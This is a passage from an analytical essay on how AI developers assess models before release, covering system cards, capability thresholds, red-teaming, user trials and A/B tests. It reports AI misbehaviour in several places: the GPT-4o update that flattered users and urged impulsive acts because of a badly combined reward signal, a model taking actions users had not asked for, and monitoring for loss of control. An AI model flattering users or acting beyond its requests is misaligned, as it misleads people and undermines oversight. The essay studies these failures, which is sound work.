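Much of this is right, because society-level effects appear only in use, and a company that never released anything would never learn about them. But GPT-2 is an odd example of the opposite policy, because OpenAI released it in four steps and studied what happened in between. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported that he also thought the post moved OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

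Slow harms will never meet that standard, because a gradual loss of skills, or a decline in the hiring of beginners, takes years to show up and longer to prove. Learning from release works best when harm appears quickly and the developer can still withdraw the product, and it requires someone to monitor for harm. GPT-5's low scores on mental health and emotional reliance, which OpenAI measured only after launch, support both the case for learning from release and the case for testing beforehand. Public use may well have shown the company which tests to write, but running them didn't require a public release, and vulnerable users had the weaker version for about two months.

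OpenAI allows for exceptions. If a model's risks came to outweigh its benefits, the company might limit the model to trusted users or constrained settings, or release tools that the model had developed instead of the model itself. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, goes further. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes its principle that progress past each capability threshold should require a demonstration of sufficient safeguards. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, at least at the thresholds, but Downes called the principle a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Another difficulty for societal consequences is that the thresholds concern what a model can do, so a model could stay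 below every one of them and still have a billion users.

### Forgone benefits

Delay can hurt people too. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. If they are right about the safety record, every month of needless delay allows crashes that the cars would have prevented. In the calculation, b is then large, and even a short wait needs a strong justification.

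This does not mean that b is large for every product, and no one has a dependable way to measure it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about policies that restrict access to AI. They are equally doubtful about estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count. The probability of ordinary flaws is easier to estimate. A developer that has released twenty versions of a chatbot can count how many had a serious fault, which gives a rough value for p.

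An assessment may also help people benefit from a system sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology can be regulated and still spread. They give the example of small drones, whose use in the United States grew quickly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016. Similarly, a hospital might buy a diagnostic system sooner if someone has tested it properly.

In September 2026 Altman said that shifting the focus to safety would have a cost, but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). A company that sells AI has its own interest in such confidence. In November Anthropic gave more specific reasons for a delay. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it postponed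 pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights. The calculation supports a delay for security, because nobody can take back stolen weights. The public could also keep using Anthropic's existing models in the meantime, so it would lose less by waiting.

### Small developers and incumbents

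A fixed cost burdens the smallest firms most. In the example above, a start-up with 100,000 users could never justify a $5 million assessment, but at a gain of $0.15 per user it could justify spending up to $15,000, which might buy a few days of testing by an outside expert. Requiring more assessment as a system reaches more people therefore answers much of this objection, especially if the start-up builds on a large developer's model and can use that developer's test results.

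Nobody knows a product's reach in advance. A small app can become popular in a month, so a sensible duty would apply again when it does. Software that only forty electricity companies use may affect millions of households. For products like that, the number of people who depend on the system is a better measure of its effect than the number of accounts.

The objection about power is harder to answer. If a developer needs permission to release a model, whoever grants it can keep competitors out, and large companies can afford the lawyers and testers that the process requires. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that licences to build or distribute powerful AI would concentrate the market. Many products would then rely on the same few models, so one weakness could be exploited in all of them, as when worms attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the staff of a few companies would have the deep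 access that safety research needs. OpenAI, which might gain from such a market, also says that competition helps prevent concentration of power.

Requiring developers to assess a system and publish the results adds to their work but gives no one the power to block its release. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements and the reporting of harmful incidents for developers of high-stakes systems, so their objection is mainly to licences. But an assessment that no outsider can act on is easy to ignore, as Facebook's was in Myanmar. Giving someone the power to refuse a release makes the assessment hard to ignore, but it also creates a gatekeeper. I don't see how to make assessments fully effective without some gatekeeping, although narrowing the grounds for refusal would limit the harm it does.

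### If organisations set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues question whether the main effort should come before release. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. They place themselves between two camps. The first, which includes many of the industry's chief executives and some of its fiercest critics, expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The second treats existing institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit them. For example, the first camp predicts rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know how trials could be made faster.

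The idea comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, which separates progress in AI methods from the building of applications, their adoption by users and spread through society. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's later commentary on the essay, adds that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day.

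If society changes slowly, it has time to respond, and the authors recommend using that time to build resilience, the capacity to take a shock and keep functioning. They borrow a classification from the scholars Marchant and Stevens, who divide the ways of governing a new technology into risk analysis and precaution, which come before harm, and liability and resilience, which come mainly after it. Like Marchant and Stevens, they think risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly because AI's risks are so hard to establish before deployment, and in the guide they warn against "the false comfort of prediction".

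Much of the work of resilience has to happen before anything goes wrong, so assessment before release is still useful. The best defences against phishing, for example, are email filters, browser warnings and trained staff. A developer whose new model writes unusually convincing emails could give samples to email providers a month before launch. Another could warn schools before term starts about a feature that does homework. Developers could also decide in advance which signs of harm to monitor, how outsiders can report them, and what would make them withdraw the product. None of these steps requires an accurate forecast of how society will change. In the calculation, this preparation reduces h, the loss from a flaw missed before release, and so weakens the case for delay.

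The position is weakest where people can adopt AI without any organisation changing first. A lonely teenager, for example, can start talking to a companion chatbot every night without an organisation's approval. The guide concedes that AI companions and "AI psychosis" took most observers by surprise, and that new capabilities now reach users all at once, without the gradual rollout that used to give them time to learn. Some organisations may also adopt AI quickly. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, but they said the rate of adoption should be watched. By December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky judged in *Load-Bearing* that AI was rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption was outrunning the ability to guard against the risks.

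Relying on resilience may also be unfair, even if it is the most effective defence. When schools, hospitals and email providers adapt to a product, they bear costs that its developer created, while the developer keeps the revenue. That seems a good reason to expect developers to do some of the preparation themselves or help fund it.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights strengthens the case for assessing it before release, because it removes most of the ways to correct a mistake later. The developer cannot recall the copies, force anyone to install a repair, or see what people do with the model on their own computers. This weakens the argument from iterative deployment, which depends on learning from use and acting on the lessons. In the last row of the table, where nobody can repair the flaw, a three-week assessment that was not worthwhile at any scale can become worthwhile above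 11 million users.

The assessors also have more to examine, because someone who downloads a model can train it further and remove its safeguards. The original version's good behaviour is therefore only partly reassuring. OpenAI says a developer considering such a release should think about a reasonable range of ways a malicious person could modify the model.

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so waiting keeps open a choice that release would end. Even a fairly small chance of learning something important can therefore justify a delay, provided that somebody uses the time to investigate.

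Narayanan and Kapoor, who defend openness, point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that costs keep falling. Restrictions would therefore require ever harsher enforcement, while malicious actors ignored them. They also doubt that safeguards inside a model can stop determined misuse, so they see less difference between hosted and downloadable models than there appears to be. Open models help outside researchers study risks and help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather control dangerous materials and equipment, which works whether or not an attacker has used AI.

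These are good arguments against banning open weights, but most of them don't show that a developer should publish a particular model without testing it first. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves admit that open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever existed, and they count the sudden release of an open-weight model among the shocks a resilient society must be ready to absorb.

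Marginal risk is the risk a new release adds beyond what people can already get from other models and ordinary web searches. If better models are already free to download, publishing another adds little danger, and a short assessment may be enough. The developer of what would be the most capable open model cannot make this argument, and has the strongest reason to assess it carefully. The comparison also needs a fixed baseline, or small increases in risk can add up unnoticed, as they could have during GPT-2's staged release.

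One compromise is to host a model for some months, study how people use it, and publish the weights only if no serious problems turn up. This delays some of the benefits of openness, and the developer has to keep the weights secure in the meantime.

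## What do developers assess before release today, and what do they leave out?

Developers of the leading models test them heavily before release. They focus on whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, whether it writes dangerous or offensive things, and whether it behaves as intended. They publish much less about matters such as energy use and the pay of the people who prepare the data, and very little about wider effects on society.

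Reuel and colleagues provide the best evidence on the base level. Between July and October 2025 they collected the documents that came with 186 model releases, along with 248 later sources such as academic papers and public leaderboards, most of them by outsiders. Volunteers with a background in AI research then scored these reports on the seven base-level categories that Solaiman and colleagues had proposed. The scale runs from 0 to 3:

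- 0: nothing about the category
- 1: a vague mention, such as "we check for bias"
- 2: a concrete result, such as a score on a named test, with little about the method
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context

A developer could score a 1 on environmental and financial costs just by naming the chips it had used, because a reader could roughly estimate both from that.

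| Category | Release reports that covered it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Disparate performance | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

(A study that tests several models counts several times in the last column.)

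Outsiders with access to a chatbot can test it extensively for sensitive content and bias by asking it questions and scoring the answers, but this won't show what the company paid its annotators. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned annotators' labour, and no outside study supplied the missing information.

### How large the gap is

Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average and third-party reports 2.64. Both numbers need some care.

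The overall average of 0.77 seems too high for what developers publish at release. Reuel and colleagues report release-time averages of 0.77 for academia, 0.56 for industry, 0.56 for non-profits and 0.36 for government bodies. Only eight of the 186 releases came from academia and 155 came from industry, so the overall average at release should be about 0.56. Their quarterly figures lead to the same result. The 0.77 probably also includes 191 results that developers published after release, although Reuel and colleagues don't state this explicitly. Those results would need to average about 2.2, which is believable because developers' later reports tended to be more thorough. The 0.56 figure is therefore the better measure of assessment before release.

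The comparison with third parties is also somewhat unfair to developers. A release report gets a zero for every category it leaves out, whereas an outside study of bias isn't marked down for ignoring energy use. The team also kept only outside papers that had passed peer review, which probably favoured detailed ones. Developers covered 429 of a possible 1,302 items (186 reports times seven categories) and averaged about 1.7 on those. So a little over half of the gap between the developers' 0.56 and the third parties' 2.64 comes from categories that developers left out, and the rest from lower scores on the ones they covered.

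Developers' own reports still scored lower in a statistical model that controlled for the developer, its country and the year. Their odds of reaching any given score were between 9 and about 100 times lower, depending on the category. These figures exclude labour, for which there was no comparison.

Scores also varied by developer. Google averaged 1.30 at release, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. xAI's three releases scored zero in every category.

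None of these scores measures how good the tests were. A developer would get a 3 for fully describing a poor test for bias, but a 0 if it ran excellent tests and kept the results private. Reuel and colleagues also left out society-level effects, so even a perfect score would give no information about effects on jobs, trust or the concentration of power.

### Less about the environment, and perhaps about bias

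Reporting on some subjects has got worse. These are yearly averages calculated from the quarterly scores.

| Year of release | Models | Environmental costs | Bias and stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

The fall in environmental reporting is too large to dismiss, even though the 2022 average covers only 17 models. The mix of developers changed over these years, which could lower the average even if no company reported less, but Reuel and colleagues found declines within companies too. Meta, for example, reported on bias in some detail for its OPT model and the first two versions of LLaMA, but only vaguely for its latest release. The trend in bias reporting is less certain. The average for the third quarter of 2025 was 1.09, higher than in any quarter since early 2023,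 though it covers only 11 models.

To find out why, the team interviewed ten people, five at companies and five at non-profits, universities and a civil society group. A model designer at an American company said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate. An evaluation developer at a Canadian company called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies would rather report nothing than look bad. Sensitive content gets more attention because an offensive reply embarrasses the company and its business customers. The model designer also said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

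Ten people recruited through the researchers' own contacts cannot show how common these motives are, but the record on environmental costs fits what they said. Developers were able to report energy use and emissions in 2022, so difficulty can't be the main reason most of them stopped. There are some practical obstacles, since emissions depend on a data centre's location, which some companies that rent out computing power refuse to disclose.

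Privacy is harder to assess because there is no generally accepted way to measure how much personal information a model might reveal, and developing one takes time. Reuel and colleagues put labour in the same group, which seems generous to the developers. The psychological harm of moderating violent material is difficult to measure, but a company or its contractor already knows how many people it hired, in which countries and at what wage.

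Developers publish some results only months or years after release, too late for customers who have already chosen a model. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing it, and environmental information for Mistral Large and Google's Gemini 2.0 took between six months and a year and a half to appear.

### A 319-page system card

System cards have become much longer since Reuel and colleagues collected their data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, has 319 pages. The two are the same model, but Fable 5 is for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and goes only to vetted partners.

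| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Summary, contents and introduction | 14 |
| Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and overall alignment risk | 42 |
| Cyberattacks | 12 |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias and elections | 18 |
| Misuse and hijacking of the model when it acts as an agent | 11 |
| Alignment: whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends | 119 |
| Model welfare: whether the model might have interests of its own | 34 |
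| Performance on benchmarks | 56 |
| Appendix, mostly interviews about model welfare | 13 |

There is no chapter on employment, the concentration of power or the environment. In the one-paragraph section on crowd workers, Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces, but it gives no wages, countries or numbers of workers. This would probably earn a 1 on the 0 to 3 scale.

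Some of the card does concern public life. Anthropic tested how even-handedly the model handles political questions, whether it would help with influence campaigns, and how it responds to people with eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. It found that replies about suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. Anthropic mostly dealt with this by changing the model's standing instructions on its own website, claude.ai, and was still working on a training fix for later models. The change probably gives less protection to people who use the same model through another company's product.

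Anthropic also acted on one society-wide concern, the overall pace of AI development. It added safeguards that detect work on building frontier models, such as designing the infrastructure for training them, because it feared helping less cautious developers. The same safeguards hinder Anthropic's competitors, so its motive is hard to separate from self-interest. Still, Anthropic restricted a product because of what widespread use might do to the world, while admitting that it was unsure how severe the risk was.

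The benchmarks include work in finance, law, office administration and healthcare, and the card uses them as evidence of how capable the model is. They would also be a natural starting point for estimating which jobs the model might change. Estimating the effect on employment would further require figures on how many firms were likely to adopt the model and whether they would use it to replace staff or help them.

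The later Fable 5.2 card keeps much the same structure. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card by a blogger who has reviewed many system cards, covers the weapons evaluations, cyberattacks, safeguards, agents, alignment and welfare in the same order.

### What other developers test

The four developers below group the most serious dangers in similar ways. The table lists the categories each developer uses to organise its assessment, not every test.

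| Danger | Anthropic, Fable 5 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | xAI, Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate category |
| Misaligned behaviour or loss of control | Yes | Yes | Exploratory | Yes |
| Manipulation | Tests of influence campaigns and election integrity | Outside the risk framework | Yes | Yes |

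The entries come from the Fable 5 card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). None of the four developers uses employment, inequality or the environment as an organising category.

OpenAI has a method that comes closer than most tests to forecasting how a model will behave in real use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a sample of past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write another. Software labelled the new replies, and from those labels OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies after release would break its rules on harassment. It also expected prohibited sexual content to rise from 50 to 70 per 100,000 replies and unacceptable replies about mental health to fall from 30 to 20. When OpenAI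 checked the method on GPT-5.5, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.2.

Real conversations are a much better guide to what a model will encounter than invented test questions. But they come from people who used the old model, and a new one may attract different users or requests. The method also counts replies without measuring how they affect the people who read them.

A developer can test a model but release it before publishing the results. Google promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities, limitations and risks. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) found that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but without that report, people outside the company could not judge the tests.

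Developers also revise cards after publishing them. Two weeks after release, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk in the Fable 5 card's summary from "low" to "very low", to match the main text. OpenAI added results on prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August, more than three weeks after publishing it. Corrections are useful, but someone who reads a card months later may see results from tests that played no part in the decision to release.

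### From test results to a release decision

Most of these companies use capability thresholds. They decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous, test for them, and require stronger safeguards if a model has them. OpenAI's version is called the Preparedness Framework. As revised in April 2025, it works roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track. Each must create a risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy.
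2. Staff test the model for these capabilities and report the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group.
3. The group judges whether the model has reached the High threshold, where it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, or the Critical threshold, where it could open up new ones.
4. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development as well.
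5. The group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

In July 2026 OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity tests, the two larger models could find weaknesses in software and write parts of an attack, but they couldn't carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves, so OpenAI did not rate them as Critical. Before releasing the models, OpenAI added software that monitors their internal activity and can stop an answer partway through, and it reserved the most sensitive abilities for trusted defenders.

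A High rating therefore leads to more safeguards, but not necessarily to a delay. The same was true of a Critical rating in September, when GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to give the model's advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers, and then to more people working on defence. It also monitored the model for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers had it use tools, and said this monitoring took significant computing power.

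Anthropic's release of Fable 5 followed a similar logic. In April 2026, Anthropic had given an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of organisations that defend important software. By June it considered its safeguards strong enough for a public release. When Fable 5 detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that some of those requests were harmless. It had made the safeguards overcautious so that it could release the model sooner.

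This is a form of staged release. OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, whereas these companies release one model to everybody and hold back particular abilities. Their approach seems better suited to risks that depend on who is asking. It does less to address the effects of millions of people making permitted requests, such as asking for help with an essay or with work that a junior colleague used to do.

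The thresholds also depend heavily on judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not help someone create a new kind of chemical or biological weapon enough to cross the relevant threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In a biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. No plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was still below the threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have put it above. OpenAI had left the same question open with GPT-2.

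Thresholds have one clear advantage over a general promise to consider harm: a company has to give a reason for releasing a model that reaches one. No developer in the table has a comparable threshold for effects on employment or social life. OpenAI's criteria would make one difficult to write because job losses, though they could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, would come gradually, and a government could remedy some of the harm with benefits or retraining.

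### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

The original version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. Persuasion, which is much closer to public life than the others, stayed in the framework until April 2025, and OpenAI tested for it before release. In 2024 it compared political articles by GPT-4o with ones written by professionals. The model's articles were no more persuasive overall, though they did better in three of twelve cases, and OpenAI rated the risk from its text as medium.

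The April 2025 revision removed the category. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (its written rules for how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations.

Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that it was a mistake to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI cared more about revenue than about its effect on society. Another researcher, who spoke to Fortune anonymously, defended the change. The researcher said that terms of service seemed a reasonable way to handle disinformation, and that persuasion is vaguer than a chemical attack and difficult to evaluate before release.

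The American experiment on covert persuasion supports part of this defence, because a test in arranged conversations would have greatly overstated the effect in ordinary use.

But tests for biological weapons have the same weakness, because they measure what a model can do, not how many people will try it. Companies run them anyway because the worst case is so bad. The stronger argument for treating persuasion differently is that its worst case is usually less deadly and easier to reverse. That justifies a higher threshold, and perhaps a cheaper test, but it hardly justifies having no threshold.

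OpenAI's replacements also cover only some of the ways persuasion might do harm. A ban on political campaigning can stop a customer OpenAI catches, but it doesn't apply to a slant the company itself introduces by accident. It is also very hard to enforce against people running a downloaded copy of a model, and OpenAI published open-weight models only four months after the change.

OpenAI had taken manipulation out of its framework, but in September 2025 Google DeepMind added it to the dangers it tracks. Google DeepMind (2025) defined harmful manipulation as a model's power, if misused, to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The category remains in the 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and xAI assesses manipulation as well. Google DeepMind calls its threshold exploratory, which is fair given how poorly anyone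 can predict persuasion in ordinary life, but both companies found it practical to test for manipulation.

### Who runs the tests

Developers run most of these evaluations themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* attributes 68% of the 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards to the developers, which leaves about 166 from outside organisations. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some get money from the developers whose models they help evaluate. The rest of the outside evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

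The count averages about seven evaluations per card, far fewer than the Fable 5 card contains, so it may be a poor guide to the balance in the newest and longest cards. It also depends on what evaluators and funders choose to disclose.

Developers have the best access to their models, so internal tests are not necessarily worse than outside ones. Anthropic itself reported the worse replies about suicide, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to take actions the user had not asked for. But readers cannot know which unfavourable results a company left out. Outside testers can help if they are free to publish. The Fable 5 card includes work by the non-profit evaluator METR, private companies and a British government institute.

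Those testers mostly examined dangerous capabilities and the model's behaviour. By contrast, outsiders do most of the detailed work on social impact after release, without information that developers hold. For example, an independent expert could estimate a model's electricity use from the type and number of chips and the length of training, but only if the developer disclosed those details.

### What the laboratories study after release

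The developers have not ignored jobs, loneliness or politics. They mostly study them after release and publish the results separately from the system cards.

Anthropic's Economic Index, begun in February 2025, is the best-known programme on work. In its founding paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used software to sort Claude conversations without staff reading them, and matched them to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Programming and writing made up almost half of the use. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. In 57% of cases they worked with the model, for instance to learn something or improve a draft, and in 43% they handed the task over to it.

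This is much better than guessing which jobs AI might affect. But a conversation about a contract may come from a lawyer, a student or someone using AI instead of hiring a lawyer, and it doesn't show whether anyone lost work as a result. Anthropic also can't see how people use its competitors' models.

OpenAI has done similar work on a wider range of uses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in mid-2024 to more than 70% a year later. An assessment that covered only employment would miss most of what people do with ChatGPT.

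OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a four-week trial on emotional well-being with nearly a thousand people. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. They chose how much to use it, so the trial could not establish that heavy use made them lonelier. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its pre-release tests.

Google DeepMind similarly used the evaluations from its manipulation research as the basis for testing Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2026). Such research may help assessment before release most by showing the developer what to look for in the next model.

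There is no equivalent yet for the Economic Index. Anthropic could, for example, compare the tasks people give Claude with the tasks a new model does much better, and publish a rough forecast of which occupations the model will affect. The company has both kinds of information before a release. The forecast would often be wrong, but outside economists could check it against payroll records a year later.

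## How well can consequences be foreseen before release?

The main ways a developer can look for harmful consequences before release are expert red-teaming, simulated conversations, controlled trials with users, limited early access, and forecasts of which jobs a model could change. None of these methods measures what happens in society after release, so developers have to infer the consequences from the results.

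*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* uses misinformation to illustrate the gap between testing a model and foreseeing its effects on society. Testing a model alone can show how often it states falsehoods. Whether people believe them depends on who is reading and how the app presents the answer, so researchers have to study people using the model. Whether a country then trusts its news less also depends on its fact-checkers and how its people share information.

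In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found that most examined the model but ignored the setting in which people would use it. They called this a context gap. They also found few tests of images, sound or video, and none for several social risks. Developers can fix those two shortages by writing more tests of a familiar kind, but closing the context gap requires evidence about people.

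### Expert red-teaming

Red-teaming means asking people to make a system misbehave before anyone else does. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes the usual procedure: gather critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to provoke unwanted behaviour, and use what they find to fix the model and test later ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a large exercise of this kind. From March to June 2024, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o, which can listen and speak as well as read and write. Ten began with single exchanges on an early version, and in the last phase 65 held live conversations through the phone app. OpenAI's testing found rare cases in which the model replied in an imitation of the user's voice, and the company added software that cuts off the sound if the voice strays from the approved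 ones. Open-ended testing suits this kind of fault because people recognise it when they first hear it, even if nobody thought to look for it.

Red-teamers are less likely to find rare faults. If they hold 5,000 conversations, they will almost certainly see a fault that appears at random in one conversation in 1,000, but they have about a 5% chance of seeing one that appears in one in 100,000. A product with 100 million conversations a day would produce that rarer fault 1,000 times daily. Skilled attackers do better than chance, but mainly on faults that an attack can provoke. Someone who probes a chatbot for an afternoon also uses it very differently from someone who confides in it every evening for a year.

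*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* argues that testers should also examine the organisation that builds the model and the society that will use it, as red teams in other fields often do. For example, testers cannot learn from prompting a chatbot that its developer tends to ignore them.

### Simulated conversations

In a simulated conversation, a second model plays the user, and often a third grades the result. Developers can run thousands of these overnight and test every new version in the same situations, which makes it easy to see whether a version has got worse. Long simulations can also catch a model that behaves well at first but gives in under pressure. OpenAI has noted that signs of risk may be spread over many messages or hidden in an otherwise ordinary conversation, where a test of single replies would miss them.

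The simulated user is the weak point in simulating how people will use a model. *ChatBench* compared models working alone with people using them, across 396 questions and 7,336 conversations. A model's accuracy when working alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it. Training a simulator on some of the real conversations raised the correlation between its estimates and the real results by more than 20 points on new questions. Simulation can therefore improve, but it needs records of how people behave, and for a new product the developer has only records from older products.

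### Controlled trials with users

A trial measures people's responses directly. Before giving GPT-4o a voice, OpenAI tested whether the voice could change political preferences, with more than 3,800 participants in American states without close Senate races. Some participants listened to a recorded message and others had a conversation, and in both cases the speaker was either the model or a person. The model's recordings had 78% of the effect of the human recordings, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations. A week later, the model's effects were close to zero. OpenAI had set its thresholds in advance and rated the voice as low risk for persuasion.

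Trials are good at measuring common effects that appear quickly. Detecting small effects takes many participants. A simple trial needs about 16/d² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. If d is 0.1, roughly the effect on loneliness of two weeks without AI, each group needs about 1,600 people, though measuring everyone before and after can reduce that number considerably. A four-week trial cannot show the effects of a year of use, however many people take part.

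### Limited early access

A developer can also give a new version to a few real users first. In an A/B test, a random sample of users gets the new version while others keep the old one, and the developer compares the two groups. This is much less artificial than a laboratory trial because people use the product for their own purposes.

Large developers can study rare harms this way. OpenAI estimates that 7 in 10,000 ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose the old version of a system has that rate and the developer can detect these signs perfectly. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a new version doubles the rate, the developer needs about 34,000 users on each version. To notice a 10% increase, it needs about 2.4 million on each. Among 100 million users, that 10% increase would mean 7,000 more people showing such signs each week, but hardly anyone except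 a large developer could detect it.

An A/B test can find only what the company measures, however, and companies usually measure whether people like the product.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

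During training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

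An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 7 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 4 and 9. If feedback gets a quarter of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 6.5 to 5.25. If it gets half, the flattering reply scores higher, 6.5 to 6. So two changes that each shift a quarter of the weight to feedback could both pass when tested separately but fail when combined.

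OpenAI had put the update through its normal review.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide | Included no test for sycophancy |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers thought it "slightly off" |
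| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The offline evaluations looked good because none of them measured sycophancy. The A/B test was worse because it relied partly on the same sort of ratings that had helped cause the sycophancy, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well. Adding more users to the test would have left this bias in place and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

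The expert testers came closest to foreseeing the problem. They noticed that something was wrong, although they didn't name sycophancy and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and launched, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

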